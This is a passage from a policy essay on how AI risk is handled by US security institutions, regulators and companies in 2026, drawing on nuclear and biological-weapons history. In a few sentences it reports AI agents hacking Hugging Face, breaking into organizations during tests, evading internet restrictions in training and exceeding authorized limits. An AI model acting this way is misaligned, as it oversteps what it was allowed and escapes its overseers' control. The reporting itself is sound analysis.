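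On 3 December the companies and the task force agreed on deadlines. By the end of the year each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor. By the end of January 2027 it should have minimum standards for its internal controls, and it "will aim" to have an independent committee of its board review compliance (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). An auditor may be reluctant to criticize the company that hired it. Financial auditing has the same weakness, but the law punishes false accounts, and nothing comparable backs the accord.

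The Justice Department has its own Super Intelligence Task Force to coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI. The National Law Review reports that a memorandum of 13 October set it up and that the department announced it on 5 November. Its members include representatives of the FBI and the department's National Security Division. Prosecutors should notify the task force, if it asks them to, before they open an investigation or file charges. According to the National Law Review, this will tend to slow them down. The task force will also advise on proposals to promote AI "without burdensome regulation", which gives it a conflict of interest similar to that of the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

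Also in November, the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office. The new name follows an order of 29 September that told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official documents, while keeping the legal definition. Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) reports that existing programmes and partnerships continue unchanged. The office runs the Maven Smart System, which grew out of a project the Pentagon began in 2017 to analyse drone video. The armed forces therefore wanted AI years before the best-known warnings about superintelligence.

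### Who pays

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, 77 percent more than the year before, according to Tom's Hardware (*Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, 2026). Data centres and their chips explain most of the growth, though some of the spending, such as Amazon's on warehouses, has little to do with AI.

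No reliable public total exists for Pentagon spending on AI, partly because much of the money is inside weapons programmes and secret budgets. The department's fiscal 2026 budget request was the first with a separate section for autonomous systems. The department requested $13.4 billion for them, mostly for drones and other vehicles rather than for AI models. Even the whole amount is less than 2 percent of what the four companies planned to spend.

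The contracts with AI developers are smaller still. If the Pentagon had paid the maximum on all four contracts from July 2025, it would have spent $800 million, or about 0.1% of $725 billion. Anthropic's share was small next to its revenue, which was running at $14 billion a year in February 2026 and more than $47 billion in May. Harris and Cho found only one contract with Anthropic on the government's spending website, a State Department award of $18,960.

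The government is therefore mainly a customer for AI systems that others paid to develop. When the military funded nearly all academic physics, a physicist who refused its money had few other sources of funding. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and more than tripled its revenue within about three months. The dispute probably caused only a little of that growth, although Claude became the most popular free iPhone app in the United States the day after Hegseth's announcement. The company could afford to refuse, as one would expect from Leicht's argument about private money.

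### Can the government control what it doesn't pay for?

A government can gain power over a company without paying it, because it also makes and enforces the law. The Pentagon provided only a small share of Anthropic's revenue, but Hegseth's original ban would have cost the company far more than its contract. Amazon and Google are military contractors that have invested in Anthropic and sell access to Claude. If they had been forced to stop all business with Anthropic, the company might have lost much of the computing power it runs on. Some defence contractors stopped using Claude immediately, while others waited. A judge blocked the wider ban.

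Export law proved even more powerful in the short run. On 9 June Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for a small group of organizations that defend computer systems. Three days later the Commerce Department, a civilian agency that had not paid for the models, reportedly barred any foreign national from using them, including those living in the United States. Anthropic then shut off both models for every customer, presumably because it could not quickly check everyone's nationality. The models stayed off the market until the department lifted the controls on 30 June, eighteen days after imposing them.

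The main bodies with some control over American AI companies are as follows.

| Body | What it can do | Can companies refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Decide which models count as covered frontier models and help test them | Yes |
| Defense Department | Choose suppliers, and exclude a company from its supply chain | Only by giving up military business or winning in court |
| Commerce Department | Restrict exports of chips and models | No, unless a court intervenes |
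| Justice Department and FTC | Investigate and sue under existing laws | No |
| Super Intelligence Force | Coordinate agencies, request reports and recommend policy | Unclear |
| State governments | Require safety plans and reports of serious incidents | No |

Most of these powers let officials stop or exclude something. They don't let anyone in government tell Anthropic's researchers what to work on, whereas Bush could direct research by choosing which projects OSRD funded. Security institutions can apparently gain a veto over parts of an industry without being its main funder, but they would probably need much more money to direct its research.

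The companies also still know more than the government does. In 2026 officials depended on AI companies to tell them about accidents, whereas in 1943 the Army decided what each physicist was allowed to know. This dependence is one reason Michael's reporting system could become important even if it has almost no budget.

### Who has actually stopped anything?

The clearest examples of restraint in 2026 came from the companies. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, the company halted part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, as its *Path to Astra* (2026) explains. After finding that its models had broken into three organizations during tests, Anthropic suspended outside cyber evaluations and stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

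On 20 September an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. The company then said it would pause training and testing of its most capable models when they used tools, the Press Trust of India reported. Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests.

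Accidents prompted these pauses, as they did the 2014 pause in gain-of-function research, but this time no government imposed them. OpenAI can end its pauses whenever it likes. It began releasing a powerful new model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, between its first and second pauses.

Governments have done less. On 25 September, after Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, the United States announced a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Neither limits what anyone may build, but both could help if an AI system from one country accidentally attacked computers in the other, because officials could explain that it was an accident.

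Some states have gone further than Washington. California requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York's similar law takes effect on 1 January 2027. These laws require companies to be more open but do not stop anyone from developing a more powerful model. The federal government has resisted some state regulation. The law firm Pillsbury reports that the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms, and that a draft bill in Congress would temporarily override certain state AI laws.

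Export controls on chips deny technology to a rival rather than restrain AI development, but they have support in both parties. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push to tighten them through the annual defence bill after a scandal about Nvidia's ties to a customer that allegedly helped supply restricted chips to China.

The November elections may change what Congress does about AI companies at home. Democrats won both chambers, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Incoming committee leaders have promised investigations. But Democrats will have 56 of 100 Senate seats, fewer than the 60 votes that most bills need, and Trump can veto what passes. Some of the incoming committee leaders have also lobbied against a special House panel on AI because it would take work away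 from their committees.

### Does being first make AI safer?

The administration does not accept that speed and safety conflict. "The risk of not being first is high," Clayton told the Wall Street Journal. He argued that falling behind would increase the dangers, particularly from adversaries, and that being first would leave the United States better able to deal with them.

The argument is strongest for hacking. A model that can find weaknesses in software is useful to both attackers and defenders, and whoever gets it first has some time to repair them. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organizations early access to an earlier model, Mythos Preview, partly for this purpose. A hostile government that developed the same ability first would have had no reason to share it.

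Leading in AI does not protect a country from its own AI systems. The agents that hacked Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, and the model that applied for visas belonged to Anthropic. The leading country is also likely to face new kinds of accidents first. Clayton's argument therefore depends on the United States using its lead to work on these problems, and so far no American official has said how large the lead must be before companies can slow down.

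Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West think that military use of AI makes it less safe. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* begins with the *risk threshold*, the level of danger a society is willing to accept from a technology. Engineers developed such thresholds for nuclear systems during the Cold War, and the armed forces came to use similar methods for other weapons. Under the Pentagon's system-safety standard, for example, a failure that could kill someone belongs in the highest risk category if it has at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening over the life of the equipment.

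Nobody has agreed on comparable thresholds for AI. Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies and some AI safety organizations have filled this gap by replacing established engineering terms with vaguer ones, such as "alignment", and by claiming that a race with China or the threat of human extinction justifies moving quickly. The armed forces then adopt general-purpose models that could not pass the tests required of other military equipment. Because such models make unpredictable errors and are open to attack, adopting them weakens the national security it was supposed to protect.

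The Defense Department's January 2026 strategy, which ranks the dangers of moving slowly above those of imperfect alignment, is close to what Khlaaf and West warned about. So is the situation the 17 former officials complain of, in which a company may lose military business because it insists on a safeguard. Anthropic agrees with Khlaaf and West that current models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, but Khlaaf and West criticize companies like Anthropic for deciding such questions themselves.

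A weakness in their argument is that the strict standards they want to defend are largely military ones. This implies that the armed forces could make AI safer by applying their usual rules to it, and that the danger comes from making exceptions for AI rather than from military involvement itself. It is also hard to measure how far standards have fallen. The Federation of American Scientists reports in *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking in Testing and Evaluation* that the Pentagon has no standardized, comprehensive safety benchmarks for AI. Without them, neither officials nor critics can easily show whether a model is reliable enough for a weapon.

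## Can scientists warn governments without handing control to security institutions?

People who discover a serious danger in a technology usually have to describe it before they know which officials will take an interest. They can call it a threat to the nation, a threat to humanity, or a risk for regulators to manage, or they can argue that it should not be a security issue at all. People often mix these approaches, but each tends to attract different allies and go wrong in different ways.

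### Warn the nation and accept the company

The best reason to talk about national security is that officials listen. Buzan, whom Wæver quotes, thought the concept had "an enormous power as an instrument of social and political mobilization". Invoking national security can also give a civilian agency legal powers it would otherwise lack, as when the Commerce Department used a defence law to demand reports from AI developers. And it can bring protection against theft by foreign spies.

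Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells add that a government can usually act at home sooner than it can negotiate a treaty, and that some measures it takes to protect itself will also protect others. A government that fears terrorists will use AI to design a pathogen might make developers limit what their models can do in biology and tighten the checks on orders for synthetic DNA, which would make people in other countries safer too. Even a measure aimed at a rival can help others. If the United States made AI companies guard their model weights against Chinese spies, the weights would also be harder for terrorists to steal.

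Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells offer biological weapons as a precedent, saying that states first gave up their programmes for national reasons and then negotiated a treaty. The American case supports this, but Britain had proposed a treaty before Nixon ended the American programme, and the Soviet Union never gave up its own.

The danger is that officials will accept the warning but choose a different remedy. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells themselves expect governments that see AI as a national-security matter to look for military uses, because the advantage over rivals could be so large, and to take less care as they spend more on the race. *Situational Awareness* drew similar criticism. Wæver worried more generally that people in power can declare something a security problem to take control of it, and that nobody can easily stop them from doing so for selfish reasons.

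Supporters can reply that the effect of a warning depends largely on which danger scientists name. A government has a reason to build a technology if a rival might get it first. But even a government that cares only about its own citizens has a reason to limit a technology that terrorists might copy or that nobody can control. Meselson made this kind of argument against germ weapons. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells likewise think that the choice between protecting the nation and protecting humanity matters less than how people describe the threat and which measures they adopt.

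This reply is persuasive, but an argument for restraint based on national interest lasts only as long as officials believe restraint serves that interest. Nixon could give up biological weapons partly because he had nuclear weapons. An official who opposes building superintelligence because nobody could control it may change his mind when an engineer tells him that the problem is nearly solved, and his concern for the nation would then be a reason to build it quickly.

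Oels (2012) reports no evidence that describing climate change as a security issue led to undemocratic procedures or extraordinary measures, which offers some reassurance about the harm security language can do. Drastic cuts in emissions did not follow either, which is less encouraging for anyone who hoped the language would bring them.

### Speak for humanity

In 2020 Sears proposed "existential security", a security policy whose purpose is the survival of humanity. In abstracts reprinted in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, he argued that people can now destroy civilization but still protect themselves with armies and balances of power, which states developed for use against one another. These cannot protect any country from a catastrophe that kills everyone. Sears thought that treating such a catastrophe as a national-security problem could even make it more likely.

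Hobson and Corry explain that he kept the Copenhagen School's formula for securitization but replaced the state with humanity. They doubt that the substitution is so simple. Humanity has no government, so somebody has to speak for it and decide what its safety requires. The most likely candidates are the officials and experts who already run security policy in powerful countries. Hobson and Corry therefore warn that existential security could become the work of "a global security elite" within the existing international hierarchy.

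They also object to the idea of a single humanity facing a single danger. Some people do far more than others to produce extreme risks, and some are far more exposed to them. Governments have used violence in the name of humanity and civilization before, often against people they excluded from both.

Their most alarming example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" of 2019. Bostrom suggested that if some future invention let small groups cause enormous destruction, preventing it might require surveillance of nearly everyone. He was exploring a hypothetical case, but almost any measure could seem justified if the survival of the species is at stake.

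Another of Sears's papers makes the worry about hierarchy more concrete. He counted a state as a great power if it could endanger all of humanity through nuclear war, climate change or AI, and found three: China, Russia and the United States. He then discussed how great powers might manage such threats, which would put the governments most able to destroy humanity in charge of protecting it.

Sears could answer that these governments already have this power and use it for national ends, so asking them to consider everyone else would hardly make them more dangerous. Lewis-Jones suggests a "common security" arrangement among the great powers. The phrase dates from the Cold War and means that rivals can be safe only together. In principle, these powers could pursue it through treaties, without a world police force.

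So far, appeals to humanity have been too weak more often than too powerful. Uchaev and Kvartalnov count every such appeal about nuclear weapons or climate change as a failure. They think talk of extinction clashes with a system of sovereign states, which is based on the assumption of an indefinite future.

However, even a weak appeal to humanity can be useful to one country. Lewis-Jones begins with Baruch's 1946 speech to the United Nations, in which he told the delegates they had to choose "between the quick and the dead". Yet his plan let the United States keep its bombs for the time being. Hobson and Corry call this danger "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity", which is how the plan looked from Moscow, whatever Baruch intended.

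### Leave it to the regulators

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells recommend treating the dangers of AI as risks for now and gradually moving them into ordinary policy. Much of what people want governments to do about AI does not require an emergency. Biden told developers to report on their training and safety tests, and drug companies and aircraft makers have long had to make similar reports. People can argue about ordinary rules in public and revise them, and the rules can last for decades. Other countries should also find it easier to adopt similar rules because they aren't directed at an enemy.

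The study behind this recommendation examined only language, so it cannot show that risk talk leads to better policy. Critics can also point out that ordinary rule-making is slow. The Commerce Department never finished its rule on AI reports, and the White House's policy on gain-of-function research came about eleven months late, a period in which AI companies can release several new models.

Some measures may also be too intrusive for normal politics. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think a government that wanted to register, monitor and control every AI system above a certain capability level would probably have to securitize AI first.

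Regulation is slow mostly because new rules take time to write. Regulators who already have the authority can act quickly. An aviation authority can ground a type of aircraft within days of a crash, and the White House paused funding for gain-of-function research in 2014 within months of laboratory accidents. Someone who prefers regulation should therefore ask legislators early to give regulators standing powers, although legislators have little reason to do so before anything has gone wrong.

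Other critics fear that talk of risk will spread security measures instead of containing them. Corry describes a common view among writers on risk that governments make exceptional measures permanent and extend them to hypothetical dangers. Wars eventually end, but there is no obvious limit to the conditions that might one day cause harm. Hobson and Corry say that preparing for every possible catastrophe might bring "a deeper and wider securitisation than anyone would originally have wished for". Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells accept part of this criticism, warning that constant talk of risk can make insecurity seem normal and lead people to police themselves.

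Corry keeps the two logics separate, so one need not turn into the other. Whether it does probably depends on what powers each rule grants and who holds them. A company might fill in the same accident form for a health agency or the Pentagon, but the Pentagon could more easily classify the answers.

### Argue for less security

A warner could also follow Wæver's advice to desecuritize. In discussing the environment, he gave several reasons for this, drawn from Buzan, Deudney and others. Most environmental damage is unintentional, while security policy deals with one party's attempts to impose its will on another. Security language also encourages people to divide the world into "us" and "them", and to look for danger abroad instead of in their own conduct. It also tends to favor existing arrangements, whether or not they deserve defending.

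The point about intentions applies well to AI accidents. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, no foreign government had told them to, and better defences against China would not have changed how OpenAI tested the agents.

Supporters of détente wanted to turn threats into challenges, a phrase Wæver takes from the German political scientist Egbert Jahn. Governments could handle challenges by ordinary means. A scientist might do something similar by taking her evidence to a health or commerce committee instead of a defence one. If people are exaggerating a rival's progress, she could publish what she knows about it. Or she could oppose military control directly, as the Chicago physicists did in 1945.

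A scientist who plays down an emergency to encourage political debate may find that public discussion of the issue stops instead. Hansen (2011), in *Reconstructing desecuritisation*, finds that scholars use "desecuritisation" for four different processes. In one, which she calls rearticulation, people actively work out a political solution to the problem behind the alarm. In another, silencing, the issue drops out of public discussion.

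Urgency is a more serious difficulty. In *The Duty to Secure*, Floyd (2024) asks whether governments can be morally obliged to use emergency measures against a real threat to survival. She argues that a government with good grounds for such measures may still choose another response, but is less free to do so as it becomes clearer that less harmful options do not work. In the summer of 1940, with the German army in Paris, Bush would have had a poor case for leaving weapons research to peacetime procedures.

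Brown (2025), in *The duty to secure and the Just war*, calls Floyd's work original but thinks its analytical version of just war theory, which relies heavily on abstract principles and invented cases, limits how widely Floyd's ideas apply. Floyd works through six hypothetical examples, including a drought, a cyberattack and a climate disaster. An author can stipulate in an invented case that milder measures have failed, but real officials seldom know this in time, and governments have hardly tried milder measures with AI.

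Someone who agrees with Wæver could accept emergency measures in a case like 1940 but insist that they end. Floyd's earlier theory of just securitization also requires governments to desecuritize. But the officials who hold emergency powers are often the ones who decide whether the threat has passed. For example, when American investigators found in 1944 that Germany had no bomb, the people who knew this were running the American bomb project.

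### Keeping control in civilian hands

Scientists who warn a government can choose not only their words but also which institutions to ask for to handle the risk. In 1940 Vannevar Bush proposed a committee run by scientists, whereas Einstein's letter had left Roosevelt free to organize the work as he liked.

The most obvious request scientists can make is for a civilian agency with its own budget. NASA kept most space exploration out of military hands, and the health department spent most of its biodefense money on work that also helped against natural disease. But the Atomic Energy Commission, also a civilian agency, built thousands of bombs because Congress had given it the job of making weapons. Its purpose mattered more than its civilian leadership. Budget size and timing matter too, since the National Science Foundation started too small and too late to replace the Navy as a funder of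 university physics.

Legislators can also write limits into the law that provides the money. In these cases, the United States came closest to this with the 2014 pause in gain-of-function funding, which was an executive decision, not a law. Funding conditions affect only those who need the funds, and the leading AI companies do not. To limit these companies, a legislature would have to attach conditions to something else they want from the state, such as permission to export their models. In 2026, Anthropic tried to limit the government instead by insisting on limits in its contract with the Pentagon, and the Pentagon excluded it as a supplier.

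Expiry dates have a poor record. OSRD closed in 1947, but by then the armed services had taken over much of its research funding. Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, and set much of it to expire, but kept renewing it, which is why Biden could apply it to AI. The 2002 money for "jump-starting" biodefense research became lasting funding. An expiry date at least forces somebody to ask for more time. It would probably work better if the law also required a report from people who do not run the programme or receive its money.

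Outside reviewers need security clearances to see what they are reviewing. Nixon's science advisers helped to end the US germ weapons programme in 1969, when the defence secretary's own analysts agreed with them. Oppenheimer's committee was as well informed when it advised against developing the hydrogen bomb in 1949, but Truman overruled it, and Oppenheimer later lost his clearance. In biodefence, the government was slow even to name a body to review its high-containment laboratories as a whole.

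A government can cut off a critic's access by revoking their security clearance. Fixed terms for reviewers would help, as would a rule that only a court could remove them early. The evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit in September 2026 will be similarly vulnerable if the companies can dismiss them.

Finally, a government can make an early offer to its rivals. Bush and Conant recommended one in September 1944, but their memorandum did not reach Roosevelt. Baruch made his offer after Hiroshima, and it failed. In 1969 Nixon gave up germ weapons without asking for anything in return, and the Soviet Union expanded its own programme anyway. None of these cases shows what would have happened if the United States had approached a rival before it had the weapon. In September 2026 Washington and Beijing agreed on a channel for AI incidents, which is a modest step but an early one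 in this sense.

These safeguards are hard to get when alarm is greatest, because officials want to move quickly and see conditions as delay. But scientists also have the most bargaining power then.

### When others repeat the warning

Wæver compares pressing change on a ruling elite to a game in which the opponent can change the rules at any time. In the 1980s, he writes, the idea that threats to security need not be military made defence experts suspicious, because it implied that governments were spending too much on armies. After the Cold War many of them adopted it, partly to stay relevant and keep security analysts in work. Environmental activists could not stop defence experts from using their phrase.

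*Mutually Assured Deregulation* examines how AI companies replied when the American government asked for advice on its AI plan in 2025, and finds that they, too, had thoroughly adopted the language of national security. Many scientists had said that AI endangered security in order to get more rules, but Amazon wrote that the country's economic and security interests were "best served by policies that enhance technological dynamism and open markets".

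Foreign governments also hear public warnings meant for Washington, including claims that a technology will decide the next war, and interpret them in their own way. Guo and Zhang point out that the Chinese government connects AI security with social stability, control of information and technological self-reliance. Officials in Beijing could therefore use a warning from California about unsafe AI to argue for more censorship or for Chinese-made chips.

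Scientists who warn governments still control what they ask for. Governments can interpret a vague request, such as the one in the 2023 extinction statement, however they like. Meselson had a specific request, that the United States stop making germ weapons, so it was fairly easy to tell whether Nixon had done it. Specific requests can still fail, as when officials rejected the Franck Report's proposal.

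Scientists can also correct people who misuse their warning, if they are still free to speak. The physicists who fought the Army's bill in 1945 had this freedom, but Rotblat had agreed to keep his reasons for leaving Los Alamos secret. Scientists who stay outside the clearance system keep this freedom but know less. Because Einstein had no clearance, the project's officials could not order him to keep quiet about the German programme, but they also did not tell him that it had failed.
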